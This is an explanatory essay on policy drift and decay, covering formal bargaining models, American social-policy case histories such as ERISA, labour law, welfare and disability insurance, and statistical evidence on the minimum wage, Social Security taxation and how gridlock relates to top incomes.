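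A policy can change even inside the gridlock interval, and the proposer, who controls the agenda, decides the direction. Each law removes the decay before anyone suffers from it, so an observer would see the voter conceding repeatedly for no apparent reason. Both players could do better by keeping the policy at some compromise and repairing it there. But the proposer can't commit to stop asking for more, so the voter has no reason to make the larger early concession that the compromise requires.

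The legislature in this example looks very capable because the policy never stops working. Whether it has kept control over the outcome depends on whether one means the proposer's control or the voter's. The voter agreed to every step, yet the policy ended up as far from her ideal as the proposer could want.

Callander and Martin also consider the case where the president, whose officials run the programmes, learns about decay before Congress does. Congress then has to guess how large a concession to demand. The president accepts the demand if the decay is bad and refuses if it is mild, so mild decay accumulates. Congress and the president therefore respond quickly to a sudden crisis, but a slow one gets worse until it is bad enough for the president to accept Congress's terms.

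An agency could repair decay too, but that would take away the proposer's leverage. Callander and Martin suggest that this is one reason Congress burdens agencies with procedures that make it hard to adapt. The political scientist Terry Moe had explained the same procedures as a way for politicians to protect their policies from whoever wins power next. Callander and Martin's model shows that legislators could have a motive to preserve the proposer's leverage, but not how often they have acted on it.

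### Blocking a repair that both sides want

In that model the proposer controls the agenda for ever. Callander and Martin (2025), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, let the opposition take it away from her. They start from the premise that voters blame the party in charge when a policy stops working, even if the other party blocked the repair. They assume this rather than derive it, pointing to studies in which voters punished incumbents for weak economies and for events that nobody controlled. Each round of the model has four steps:

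1. Some decay arrives, and both parties see how much.
2. The proposer offers a repaired policy at a position of her choice.
3. If the opposition accepts, the repair becomes law and the proposer keeps the agenda.
4. If the opposition refuses, the decay stays, both parties suffer from it, and the opposition writes the next bill.

(In a more general version, refusing only makes a change of power more likely, and the likelihood rises with the amount of decay.)

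The opposition weighs the harm from living with the decay against the value of controlling the agenda. If the decay is large, refusing a proposal hurts the opposition, so the proposer can still pull the policy towards her own ideal. If the decay is small, refusing does little harm, and the proposer has to move the policy towards a patient opposition's ideal to stay in charge.

Bargaining fails when the decay is small and the policy is already close to what the opposition wants. The proposer then has almost nothing to offer, so the opposition refuses and the decay stays. Both parties would prefer to repair the policy and still hand the agenda to the opposition, but the rules give the opposition the agenda only if the repair fails.

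Callander and Martin solved the model numerically, with the parties' ideals at 0 and 1 and average decay of 1 per round. When the policy is at the opposition's ideal, the opposition blocks a repair half the time. When it is at the proposer's ideal, she makes a concession more than 94% of the time. These concessions are usually small, and she reverses them in rare large jumps. A single refusal is enough to transfer control of the agenda, but at least half of the parties that gain it keep it for seven rounds or more.

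In Callander and Martin's simulations, faster decay left both parties worse off. A steady compromise halfway between the parties, with no decay, would give each an average loss of 0.25 per round. The left party's loss was 0.263 when decay averaged 0.5, 0.297 when it averaged 1, and 0.330 when it averaged 1.5. Tripling the decay therefore increased the excess over 0.25 about sixfold, from 0.013 to 0.080. More decay makes refusing a repair more harmful, which should encourage cooperation, but it also makes control of the agenda more valuable, which gives the opposition more reason to block.

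Polarisation brings parties closer to the best steady compromise, because parties that are further apart have more room to trade concessions, but it also makes that compromise worse for both. In the models of drift, however, moving the pivots apart let outcomes move further before any law could pass. Whether polarisation hinders repair seems to depend on whether the change harms both sides or benefits one of them.

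The paper's leading example is the American border security bill of 2024. Illegal immigration had surged under President Biden, and many people had concluded that existing policy no longer worked. Senator James Lankford, negotiating for the Republicans, helped write a bill that would have restricted asylum claims, expanded detention and created a power to shut the border in an emergency. Donald Trump, then the presumptive Republican nominee, argued that passing it would help Biden win re-election. Republicans blocked it in February, and in May all but one of the party's senators voted against it.

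The motive fits the model well, but the circumstances fit less well. In the model, an opposition refuses a deal when it already likes the policy and the decay is mild. Republicans in 2024 said that border policy was far from what they wanted and that the damage was severe, and in the model, an opposition in that position accepts. They may have refused because they expected to pass a better bill after winning the election.

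Brexit more closely matches the idea that blocking can bring power. Theresa May's government needed Parliament to approve a withdrawal agreement before a deadline, and failure threatened a chaotic exit. The hard-Brexit wing of her own party, in which Boris Johnson was prominent, helped defeat the agreement, and Johnson replaced her without a general election. This faction behaved like a second veto player, although Tsebelis would have counted a single-party British government as only one. The economist Ortner also found, in a separate model of two parties under divided government, that electoral considerations can lead to gridlock.

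### When is a changing world a common loss?

Many real changes mix drift and decay. Callander and Martin cite copyright law's poor fit with the training of large language models as a case of decay, but developers may gain some of what authors lose. Such a change can give one side a reason to block a full correction even when everyone would like some repair.

This example combines the two models, again with invented numbers. Suppose changes in the world move the outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 and lower every legislator's utility by 0.15 through lost quality. R gains 0.24 from the move, more than she loses in quality, so she would veto a full return to the old situation. But she still wants the damage repaired. If M writes the bill, R will accept a repair that brings the outcome back as far as 0.6, which reverses most of the drift. If R writes it, L will accept a repair that adds to the drift by moving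 the outcome to about 0.94, even though the damage and the vetoes are the same.

If the damage were more than 0.24, R would accept a complete return to 0.5. A large enough shared loss can therefore lead a veto player to accept changes it would otherwise block. Ryan and Minkoff similarly argue, in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process*, that members of Congress use spending bills to change policy during gridlock because the consequences of not passing a spending bill are so extreme. Politicians may even prefer to keep such a threat in place. Callander and Martin note that Congress keeps raising the federal debt ceiling by limited amounts instead of abolishing it, which guarantees another confrontation.

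Pure drift, with no loss of quality, hurts both sides only while nobody knows whom it will favour. In the delegation example, R would support an agency that holds the outcome at 0.5 only if she thought an upward shift was less than 70% likely, and L would support it only if she thought the shift was more than 43% likely. If both thought it was 90% likely, they could still agree on an agency that would start work after the shift, but it would have to hold the outcome between about 0.70 and 0.84, making at least half of the upward shift permanent.

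This suggests that legislators should delegate early. As long as people disagree about which interests AI will favour, both pivots may want an agency to offset AI's effects. Once the winners know who they are, their representatives will want an agency that protects their gains, or no agency at all.

### When the agency falls short

An agency can be worth having even if it offsets only half of each shift. The outcome then misses its target by 0.2 instead of 0.4, and because losses grow with the square of the miss, the expected loss falls from 0.16 to 0.04, three quarters of the possible reduction. A slow agency can do worse than an imprecise one. If a shift raises the outcome by 0.4 and reverses before there is a response to the rise, the agency's late cut lowers the outcome to 0.1, when doing nothing would have left it at 0.5.

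This arithmetic also leaves out some problems of weak agencies. Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (2004) found that officials in low-capacity agencies have less incentive to comply with the law, so the standard results about delegation no longer hold. Politicians in their model can become trapped, with little reason to make the reforms that would help. *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026), a think-tank paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the related practical point that a law is merely an expression of intent when agencies can't administer its programme.

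A competent agency that sides with the beneficiaries of drift could do more harm. Suppose that a new head takes over after the legislators have delegated, and the agency's ideal outcome moves from 0.5 to 0.9. The agency will hold the outcome at 0.9 whichever way the world shifts. M's loss is 0.81, about twice what she would have expected with no agency. She and L want to take the power back, but R vetoes it. Gridlock protects a captured agency as well as it protects a faithful one, and R would help to rein the agency in only if it went past her own ideal of 1. Callander and Krehbiel avoid this problem by keeping the agency's ideal fixed and leaving out the president, who could change it by appointing a new head.

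Courts can also limit or end an agency's power to adjust the policy. If judges let it move the policy by no more than 0.1 in either direction, it will save each legislator only 0.07 of the possible 0.16. If they strike down its power after an upward shift, the policy goes back to 0.5 and the outcome to 0.9. R voted for the agency before she knew which way the world would move, but she will now veto any law that restores its power.

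## Case histories from American social policy

In the models, every legislator knows where an outcome started, how far it has moved and who gains from the move. Researchers who study real policies have to work these out from surveys, statutes and the history of failed bills. Much of their detailed work on drift concerns American social policy since the 1930s. This work offers evidence on whether people noticed that outcomes had moved, why they couldn't agree on corrections, and how long it took them to agree.

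### How much protection Americans lost

Hacker chose the United States for his 2004 study because other scholars regarded it as the best example of a welfare state that had resisted cuts. Many of them judged welfare states by how much money programmes moved from rich to poor, but a country can transfer the same amount every year and still do less for a family when someone loses a job or gets a large hospital bill. So Hacker compared the risks families had faced since the early 1970s with the protection they got from public programmes and government-subsidised private benefits.

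To measure risk, he and Nigar Nargis of the University of Dhaka used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same families over many years. They found that the variance of family income over time more than doubled between 1974 and 1998, after adjusting for family size and general income growth. Instability peaked in the mid-1990s at about five times its level in the early 1970s. The result depends heavily on which years one compares, and Hacker called the findings preliminary.

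His figures on private benefits are easier to interpret. Between 1979 and 1998, the share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54%. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%. Coverage fell mainly because medical costs had risen much faster than wages. Congress extended public insurance to more poor families and children in the 1980s and 1990s, but this made up for only part of the loss, and by the early 2000s about 43 million Americans had no insurance.

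Employers also replaced guaranteed-income pensions with savings accounts, which left workers with the risk of a falling stock market. The value of private pension benefits fell at every income level between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, and fell fastest for the lowest paid.

Taxes and public benefits did not make up the difference. In 12 other countries, the reduction in inequality from taxes and benefits grew by an average of 10% between the earliest and latest surveys that Hacker could compare. In the United States, the reduction was slightly smaller in 1997 than in 1986.

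Drift caused only some of these losses. The new pension accounts grew out of a clause that Congress added to the tax code in 1978, with little debate. Three years later, at the urging of a benefits expert, the tax authorities ruled that workers could use the clause to save part of their own wages. Hacker counts most of this change as conversion, helped along by later tax breaks. Health insurance is a better example of drift, because the rules for private plans changed relatively little after the mid-1970s while coverage shrank.

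### One clause in a pensions law

One of those rules exempted employers who self-insure, meaning they finance their own health plans. The exemption was a clause in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) that hardly anyone noticed at the time. Until then, the states had regulated private health insurance, and most employers bought cover from insurers that pooled the medical costs of many firms.

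Large employers saw that self-insurance would free them from most state rules, from lawsuits in state courts, and from paying for the care of other firms' workers. In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 1,000 workers at a large firm, whose care costs $2,000 each a year, and 1,000 at small firms, whose care costs $4,000 each. If everyone pays the same premium, it is $3,000. When the large firm leaves and pays its own workers' bills, its cost falls to $2,000 a worker, and the small firms' premium rises to $4,000.

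Small firms can't safely follow the large employers, because a few expensive illnesses would overwhelm a plan with so few members. They have to pay the higher premium or drop their coverage. As large employers left, insurers tried harder to avoid customers with high expected costs, and people with chronic illnesses found it harder to get insurance.

With no national expansion in sight, reformers looked to the states, but the clause stopped states from regulating self-insured plans. Only Congress could change that, so employers could preserve their exemption by keeping Congress from acting. Large employers formed the ERISA Industry Committee in 1976, and it became perhaps the exemption's most vocal defender. Some unions that helped to run self-insured plans sided with the employers. This was rapid policy feedback, as a clause that almost nobody had noticed gained an organised lobby within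 two years.

Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, concluded from Hacker's work that programmes that operate through tax breaks and private employers are more vulnerable to drift than those the government runs itself. Social Security, the public pension system, fits this conclusion. Congress overhauled it in 1977 and 1983, and its rules and outcomes stayed fairly stable. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for the elderly, fits less well because the government runs it directly, yet by the early 1990s its beneficiaries were spending a larger share of their income on medical care than when it began.

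### What losers do about drift

Galvin and Hacker studied what happens after drift begins. They looked at two shrinking policies, health care and labour law, and two growing ones, welfare and disability insurance. Congress eventually reformed health care and welfare but not the other two.

They expected people who lost from drift to respond in much the same way everywhere. Organisations that had grown up around the old policy would look for new members, money and allies. New organisations would form to represent people whom the policy no longer served. Neither could change the policy, so both would try to build something around it.

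### Labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the Wagner Act) governs relations between unions and private employers. Under it, workers organise and bargain firm by firm, and employers who interfere in union elections face negligible penalties. Congress last revised it in 1959. About a third of American workers belonged to unions at the peak in the 1940s, but by 2018 only 6.4% of private-sector workers did.

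Unions made major attempts to update the Act in 1978 and 2009. Reform bills in 1992 and 1994 had majority support in both chambers of Congress, but opponents defeated them with a Senate filibuster, so in both cases a pivot did block what a majority wanted.

States couldn't pass their own versions, because the Supreme Court has long held that the Act overrides state rules on anything it arguably covers. Workers' advocates turned to employment law, which sets minimum standards for pay and conditions and lets individual workers enforce them. States have passed more and more of these laws since the 1960s. New organisations formed for workers whom the Act excluded or unions struggled to reach, such as domestic workers, day labourers and recent immigrants. A union of service employees funded the Fight for $15, a campaign of mostly non-union workers for higher wages.

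These workarounds caused new problems. Many union contracts send grievances to private arbitration, so union members can lose rights that state law gives to everyone else. Some economists argue that workers have less reason to join a union when the state offers similar protection free. The new organisations also compete with unions for donations. And because employment law doesn't help workers organise, the people who benefit from it have been unable to defend it when opponents weaken it. Employers had little reason to change their position, and in 2020 Galvin and Hacker expected the drift to continue.

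### Health care

In 1965 Congress created Medicare for the elderly and Medicaid for the poor. Most other Americans depended on insurance from an employer, and reformers tried and failed for 45 years to overhaul that arrangement. Industrial unions might have led a campaign to replace it, but they could win good insurance for their members, so they mostly tried to strengthen it. Newer groups, including some doctors and nurses, wanted the government to insure everyone, which the older groups thought too ambitious to be practical.

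In the 2000s, the businesses that had resisted reform began to lose from drift too. Between 2000 and 2007, the share of workers with insurance from their employer fell by almost 10 percentage points. Insurers were losing small firms that dropped their cover and large firms that self-insured, while Medicare and Medicaid offered them new customers. Hospitals had more patients who couldn't pay their bills, and drug companies doubted that patients could keep affording their products. All of them also feared that Congress might replace private insurance with a public programme if they kept resisting reform.

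Reformers in Massachusetts had meanwhile found a way around the federal rules, which probably prevented the state from requiring employers to provide insurance. The state instead required individuals to obtain it, an idea that conservative policy experts had first suggested. A Democratic legislature and a Republican governor agreed on the plan, and Congress adopted the same requirement in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. That Act kept employers' insurance in place and expanded coverage for people without it. The 1974 exemption, which hardly anyone noticed at the time, had helped to shape the Act.

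### Welfare

Aid to Dependent Children began in 1935 as a small programme for poor single mothers who did not work, and its basic structure lasted for six decades. The number of families receiving aid more than tripled between 1962 and 1982 and had quintupled by 1995. African Americans had moved from the South to northern cities just as unskilled jobs there were disappearing, more women were raising children outside marriage, and campaigners and social workers had made it less shameful to claim.

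Because the programme grew, drift mainly went against conservatives, who objected to its cost and its effects on work and marriage. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives from 1955 to 1995 and could stop major cuts. Reform was also difficult because any penalty for parents who didn't work would hurt their children. In 1970 the House passed President Nixon's plan to replace the programme, but it failed in a Senate committee, where some liberals thought it too weak and some conservatives thought it too generous.

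Reformers then went to the states. Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton gave states more and more freedom to depart from the national rules, and by Clinton's first term 43 states had permission. Wisconsin replaced the programme entirely with one based on job placement and time limits, which gave Congress a model to copy. Robert Rector of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank, brought social conservatives into an alliance with people worried about the cost.

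The programme's defenders grew weaker. The National Welfare Rights Organization, founded in 1966, led large protests for claimants but split over strategy and went bankrupt in 1975. Clinton and his allies wanted to rid the Democrats of an electoral liability, and in his 1992 campaign he promised to end the existing system. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and Congress passed welfare reform in 1996. The reform, too, created new problems, such as finding child care for mothers who now had to work.

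Whether welfare expanded depends on which outcome one measures. Galvin and Hacker count the families on the programme, but Hacker's 2004 article reports that its benefits lost value after inflation, so more families received aid while each payment bought less. People concerned mainly with the number of claimants could therefore disagree with those concerned mainly with the depth of poverty about which way the programme had drifted.

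### Disability insurance

Social Security Disability Insurance, which Congress created in 1956, pays workers who can no longer work. Beneficiaries made up 0.18% of the workforce in 1957 and 4.7% in 2016. Part of the growth came from changes outside the programme: more women had jobs and so qualified for benefits, the workforce aged, and the job market for less-educated men collapsed in the 1990s.

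But Congress also changed the rules. After the Reagan administration cut the rolls severely, a 1984 law made it harder to end someone's benefits and required officials to write new standards, which gave more weight to conditions that medical tests can't easily verify. By the mid-2000s, more than half of beneficiaries had mental or musculoskeletal conditions. Galvin and Hacker's own definition of drift excludes such rule changes, so a large part of this growth doesn't count as drift. They accept that some of it might be conversion, and base their argument on the programme's underlying design, which Congress never replaced.

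The payroll tax that funds the programme is spread across many workers, and each loses too little to organise against it. Business groups that had opposed the programme from the start mostly gave up. As the programme grew, it supported more disability lawyers, charities and advocacy groups with an interest in keeping it.

Campaigners who wanted disabled people to live and work independently left disability insurance alone and won a separate law, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which bans discrimination. The two laws work badly together. Disability insurance pays people because they can't work, and employers' lawyers have argued that anyone who accepts it can't also demand an adapted job. The Supreme Court considered the conflict in 1999 but left trial judges to resolve it case by case.

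Some of the financial pressure later eased without major reform by Congress, which shows that drift can also reverse. The share of insured workers receiving benefits fell slightly between 2014 and 2018, partly because more beneficiaries reached retirement age and moved to ordinary pensions. In 2019 the fund's trustees estimated that it could pay full benefits until 2052, twenty years later than they had estimated in 2018.

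### When the winners accept reform

In three of the four cases, the people hurt by drift found new allies and built workarounds. In disability insurance, the organising was done mostly by the programme's supporters. These efforts did not determine whether Congress acted, and how those who had been blocking reform were faring seems to have mattered more. By 2009, insurers and hospitals were losing money under the old arrangement, much like the veto player in the models who accepts a correction because the damage hurts her too. Employers were still gaining from weak labour law, and in disability insurance hardly anyone lost enough to fight.

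Welfare reform is harder to classify. Many Democrats had come to see the programme as a burden, which fits the pattern, but they had also just lost Congress. Health care reform also followed a change in party control, passing only after Democrats had won both Congress and the presidency. Galvin and Hacker argue that drift altered which groups existed, what they wanted and which solutions they had ready when an election gave them an opening. They don't claim that it brought about either law by itself.

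Party control doesn't explain the timing very well either. *Analysing policy change* (Policy & Politics, 2010), a summary of work by Daniel Béland and Alex Waddan, points out that Clinton failed at health reform, an issue that should have favored his party, but succeeded with a welfare law well to the right of the party's usual positions. Béland and Waddan look to ideas as well as institutions for an explanation.

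### How long reform took

Galvin and Hacker don't calculate how long each mismatch lasted, but the events they describe allow rough estimates. The table counts from the first clear sign that national politicians (or, for housing, organised groups) were trying to deal with the problem. They added the milder housing case as a check, drawing on a history by Chloe Thurston. Mortgage lenders had treated women as worse risks than men since the 1930s. As more women took paid jobs, and evidence grew that they were safer borrowers than lenders assumed, women's groups sued, lobbied and pressed regulators until Congress banned the practice.

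| Policy | Early attempt to deal with the mismatch | Major revision | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's access to mortgages | Pressure on lenders in the 1960s and early 1970s | 1974 | Up to 14 |
| Health care | Clinton's plan, 1993 | 2010 | 17 |
| Welfare | House vote for Nixon's plan, 1970 | 1996 | 26 |
| Disability insurance | Reagan's cuts to the rolls, early 1980s | None by 2020 | Nearly 40 |
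| Labour law | Failed reform bill, 1978 | None by 2020 | 42 |

The starting dates are debatable. In 1993 the Clinton White House said that the number of uninsured Americans had been rising since the 1980s, and counting from then would add about ten years to the health care figure. An earlier date would also be reasonable for labour law, since union membership had been falling for decades by 1978. But for the four main cases, any sensible starting date gives a wait of well over a decade.

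Writing and passing laws took very little of that time. Congress passed the welfare and health care reforms within two years of the elections that made them possible. The rest of the time was spent waiting for a coalition that could overcome every veto. An institution that drafts laws quickly would therefore have saved hardly any time in these cases.

Faster drift may have made agreement easier. Coverage from employers fell by 12 percentage points in the 19 years to 1998, then by almost 10 points in the seven years to 2007, just before the businesses that had blocked reform changed their position. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the figures come from different surveys and a financial crisis also followed. It does match the fast-drift example in the models, where even the legislator who first gained from drift soon wanted it to stop.

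### Medicare's missing drug benefit

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it left out most prescription drugs, although two rival proposals had included them. As drugs became a much larger part of medicine, the programme's protection shrank. Congress debated the gap for decades before a Republican president and Republican Congress filled part of it in December 2003.

In *Policy drift and its reversal*, Shpaizman (2017) used this case to ask why people who favoured drift would choose to end it. She argues that they differ from people who wanted an update all along, and that they promote one when maintaining the drift no longer suits them. This adds to Galvin and Hacker's account of health care, where the industry came to accept a reform that others had designed, because people who switch sides early enough can write the reform themselves.

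The details of the 2003 law are consistent with that. It expanded the role of private health plans in Medicare, which conservatives had wanted for years, but left large gaps in drug coverage. According to The American Prospect (2003), a person would pay $750 of the first $2,250 of drug costs in a year, plus a premium, and then the full cost of more than $2,500 of further drugs. The law also barred people from buying extra insurance to cover those gaps. Hacker wrote soon afterwards that he expected the law to cover only a very small share of the elderly's drug costs, so he is unlikely to have considered it a full reversal.

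Here too, states had already built workarounds, in this case programmes that helped people buy drugs. Weissert and Miller, in *Punishing the Pioneers*, describe how federal politicians learned from these programmes and then made the most generous states pay for much of the new benefit. A state that expects this treatment has less reason to step in the next time a federal programme drifts.

### Is gridlock neutral?

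Hacker and Pierson argued in a magazine article that "gridlock is not neutral", because policies drift while Congress passes nothing. They were replying to people who welcome gridlock because it keeps either party from imposing its programme. They thought gridlock produced policies that were neither centrist nor stable, and that it slowly and steadily made governance worse.

The case histories support the claim that gridlock isn't neutral. Nobody who voted for the Wagner Act chose a private sector in which one worker in sixteen belongs to a union, and employers got that outcome without a repeal. But gridlock didn't always favour the same side, since it also let welfare and disability insurance grow for decades despite conservative opposition. The further claim of steady deterioration is harder to assess. It fits health insurance before 2010 fairly well, but the finances of disability insurance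 improved without a major reform, and whether the earlier growth of welfare was a deterioration depends on one's politics.

### How far to trust these cases

Galvin and Hacker chose their policies because they had drifted a long way and other researchers had studied them well. This is reasonable for learning what follows large drift, and they knew relatively little about two of the four cases when they picked them. The housing case suggests that the same responses appear, more weakly, when drift is modest. But these cases can't show how often rules drift or how often legislatures correct them early. Galvin and Hacker also didn't compare them with policies that hadn't drifted. Interest groups adapt, split and look for friendlier courts in most areas of politics, so some of what Galvin and Hacker attribute to drift might have happened anyway.

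It is also hard to know what would have happened if Congress had acted. Private-sector unions might have shrunk under a modernised Wagner Act too, though perhaps by less. Employers dropped health insurance mainly because it had become so expensive, and it is uncertain how well Clinton's plan would have controlled costs. The cases are more convincing where opponents defeated a specific bill than where reformers never proposed one, because one can at least ask what the bill would have done.

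The choice of baseline also matters. When Farrell recommended Hacker's argument on his blog, one reader asked, "risk compared to what?" and mentioned the Depression and two world wars. Another pointed out that the elderly used to be the poorest group in society, and Hacker agrees in his article that their poverty fell sharply in the 1970s. Hacker compares recent decades with the years just after the Second World War, when jobs and marriages were unusually secure. Recent decades would look much better compared with 1935, but coverage has still declined since the 1970s.

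Intent is the hardest thing to prove, because a party that blocks a bill may want the outcome to drift or may simply dislike the bill. The defeat of Clinton's health plan left better evidence than most cases. The conservative strategist William Kristol warned that passing the plan would revive the Democrats' reputation as the protector of the middle class. The White House had explicitly presented it as an answer to growing insecurity, so its opponents knew what they were rejecting. Such records are rare, and Hackett notes in *Litigating Policy Drift* that even in court, defendants can plausibly deny that they intended controversial outcomes. The problem matters less under the broad definition of drift, which doesn't require intent.

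Another objection is that the rules in these cases weren't really fixed. Congress amended Medicaid, welfare and disability insurance many times. Waddan and colleagues think drift requires a high standard of evidence, which is hard to meet when Congress passes a few small laws every decade, any of which might explain part of the change. Galvin and Hacker reply that the amendments in health care fell far short of restoring the earlier outcome. This reply holds for health care and labour law, where small changes didn't alter the main trend, but it is weak for disability insurance, where the 1984 law helped to produce the trend. *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* describes drift as an "intuitively appealing label" for a pattern that researchers seem to find in many fields, and that appeal makes it easy to apply the label too widely.

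The cases also can't settle whether institutions lose control without noticing. Someone noticed in every case. Unions, presidents, governors and lobbyists argued about these policies for decades, but Congress could not agree on what to do. Researchers, however, chose these policies partly because they were so contested. If an outcome had moved just as far without complaint, it would have left no failed bills or protest groups to study, and it would probably not have become a case history.

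## Statistical evidence on fixed and self-adjusting rules

Many laws contain a fixed number, which researchers can compare with statistics on prices, incomes or population to find drift that nobody has complained about.

### How researchers detect drift

In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) complained that scholars of gradual change had no clear indicators for telling drift, conversion and layering apart. They proposed observable signs of each and checked them against existing studies of political economy.

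Anyone who claims that a policy has drifted has to rule out revision and conversion, state a baseline, and show that changed circumstances moved the outcome away from it. Whether drift shows up can depend heavily on the measure. Galvin and Hacker mention regulators whose inspector numbers have not kept pace with the population. A count of inspectors would show no change, but the number of inspectors per workplace would show a decline.

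A researcher who says that someone chose the drift must also show that an update was available and failed. Voting records provide only part of that evidence. The political scientist Nathan Kelly points out in *The effects of the filibuster on U.S. economic policymaking* (Equitable Growth) that votes to end debate often happen when nobody is filibustering, so counting them exaggerates obstruction. The count also misses bills that leaders never brought forward because they knew the bills would fail.

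### The federal minimum wage

The American federal minimum wage is a clear example of policy drift. It rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009, the last increase under a law passed two years earlier, and was still $7.25 in November 2026. According to a Los Angeles Times commentary, *The Democrats' first 'affordability' remedy should be raising the federal minimum wage* (2026), inflation has reduced its buying power to $4.64 in 2009 dollars. It would have to be $11.33 to keep up with prices.

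The size of the loss depends on the baseline year. The 2009 and 1968 values below come from the commentary, and the 1938 value is a rough calculation from consumer prices.

| Baseline | Minimum wage then | In 2026 dollars | Today's $7.25 by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First federal minimum, 1938 | $0.25 | About $6 | About 20% higher |
| Peak, 1968 | $1.60 | $15.81 | 54% lower |
| Last increase, 2009 | $7.25 | $11.33 | 36% lower |

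Campaigners tend to use 1968 as the baseline, which gives the largest fall. The last increase is a better baseline for measuring drift, because the fall since then has happened without a new decision. The 36% loss is measured against prices. Wages usually grow faster than prices, so the minimum wage has fallen even more relative to what other workers earn.

The buying power of $7.25 also doesn't quite measure the rule's effect on people's pay. Employers in most places now have to offer more than $7.25 to find anyone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 5% of hourly workers at or below the federal minimum in 2009, and only about 1% in 2024. Common Dreams' *16 Years Without a Federal Minimum Wage Hike Is an Outrage* (2025) reports that even in Louisiana, where pay is low, the median home health or personal care aide earned $10.18 an hour in 2024. So the drift has left a rule that constrains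 few employers, rather than millions of people working for the equivalent of $4.64, and a good deal of the effect on pay depends on how tight the job market is.

Many states have stopped relying on the federal minimum wage. CBS News' *Is your state raising its minimum wage in 2026?* (2026) lists 22 states raising their own minimum during the year and 20 still at the federal rate of $7.25. About 129 million people, nearly 40% of the US population, live in those 20 states.

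Voters in Washington State tied the minimum wage to prices in 1998. The rate rose from $8.55 in 2009 to $17.13 in 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Millions of US Workers Set for 2027 Pay Hike* (2026) reports an inflation adjustment to $17.73 in January 2027. Inflation alone would have brought the 2009 rate to only about $13.40 by 2026. Most of the additional increase came from a second ballot measure, in 2016, which raised the base rate. Indexation kept inflation from eroding the minimum wage, but voters had to pass a new measure to raise its real value.

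Congress has considered raising the federal minimum wage several times since the last increase in 2009. In 2014, a bill to raise it to $10.10 and then index it won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number needed to end debate. This fits the pivot model well, although the Republican House would probably have stopped the bill anyway. In 2021, an amendment to raise the minimum to $15 got only 42 votes, short of a simple majority. Supporters tried again in April 2025 with a bill for at least $17 over five years. The disagreement is partly about how large an update should be, and the 2021 vote is evidence against blaming the filibuster for the whole period without an increase.

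### A tax that reaches more people each year

A fixed threshold can also make a rule apply to more people as prices and incomes rise. Until 1984 Social Security pensions were free of federal income tax. A law passed in 1983 made up to half of a pension taxable for people whose other income plus half their pension exceeded $25,000 if single, or $32,000 for couples. In 1993 Congress added a second pair of thresholds, $34,000 and $44,000, above which up to 85% is taxable. It indexed none of the four thresholds to inflation. The $25,000 threshold would now have to be about $80,000 to have kept up with prices since 1984.

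A single retiree in 1984 with a pension of $8,000 and other income of $12,000 had an income of $16,000 for this test, so she owed no tax on the pension. Prices have slightly more than tripled since then, so a single retiree today with three times her income, a pension of $24,000 and other income of $36,000, is no better off than she was. But his income for the test is $48,000, well above both thresholds, and $16,400 of his pension is taxable.

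Fewer than one in ten beneficiaries paid this tax at first, and about half do now. The 1993 law explains part of the increase, but it did not change the lower thresholds, which determine who pays any tax.

This drift is public, since the trustees who report on Social Security's finances include the growing revenue in their forecasts. A legislator who wants to index the thresholds therefore has to find the money elsewhere. In 2025 Congress layered a new rule on top of the drift. It left the thresholds unchanged but gave people over 65 a $6,000 deduction, which isn't indexed either, shrinks as income rises and expires after 2028.

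Congress may have intended the tax to spread, so the case that it lost control is weaker here than for the minimum wage.

### Does inaction help the rich?

Both of these examples concern a single number. In *Conditional status quo bias and top income shares*, Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2014) studied a broader question, whether top incomes in the United States grow faster when Congress finds it hard to act. They reasoned that if other forces are already increasing inequality, a gridlocked Congress lets them continue.

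Their outcome was the share of income, before taxes and government transfers, that goes to the richest 1% of earners, which rose from just under 9% in the mid-1970s to 22.5% in 2012. They used yearly data from 1940 to 2006 and two main measures of gridlock. One was the ideological distance between the median senator and the sixtieth, whose vote is needed to end a filibuster. The other was the amount of legislation Congress enacted, weighted by importance. They controlled for several rival explanations, including tax cuts, financial deregulation and interest rates.

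Both measures moved with the top 1%'s share of income in the expected direction. Kelly's *How Institutional Gridlock in U.S. Politics Benefits the Rich* puts the results in more familiar terms. If the distance between the two senators grows by as much as the distance between John McCain and Richard Lugar, both Republicans, the top 1%'s share rises by nearly four percentage points. A Congress that passes relatively few laws is associated with a share six points higher than an average Congress. These effects are very large for a share that has ranged over about 15 points in a century.

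They are so large partly because the model lets effects build up. Kelly's *Status Quo Bias Models*, an appendix to a later book, gives the estimates, which cover 67 years. In the main version, the top share moves each year about 18% of the way from its current level to the level the other variables would eventually produce. The final effect of a lasting change in one of those variables is therefore about five and a half times its first-year effect.

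The estimates are less secure than the summary suggests. When Kelly adds tax rates, deregulation and interest rates, the top income share closes 43% of the gap each year. The long-run effect of filibuster distance falls by about two thirds, and its coefficient is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of legislative output falls by roughly half but stays significant. Gridlock could raise top incomes by keeping taxes low, and a model that holds taxes constant would hide that effect, so part of these declines may not count against the theory. It is harder to reconcile the theory with the finding that, when the top share was already high, greater polarisation between the parties in the House went with slower growth in that share.

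As drift would predict, inaction (measured by how few laws pass) is associated with a rising top share only when inequality is already moderate or high. The Roosevelt Institute's *How US Policymaking Institutions Reinforce Inequality and Favor the Status Quo* repeats this finding, with data that again end in 2006, and also finds that Congress becomes less active as inequality rises. It says that none of this proves causation.

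The test can't separate several possible explanations. Inequality and gridlock both declined in the middle of the twentieth century and rose after about 1980, so the 67 yearly observations are closer to a record of two big swings. Globalisation or changes in technology could have driven the top income share while Congress became less productive for other reasons. Volscho and Kelly (2012), two members of the same team, had attributed changes in much the same series to rightward shifts in Congress, weaker unions and lower taxes on high incomes.

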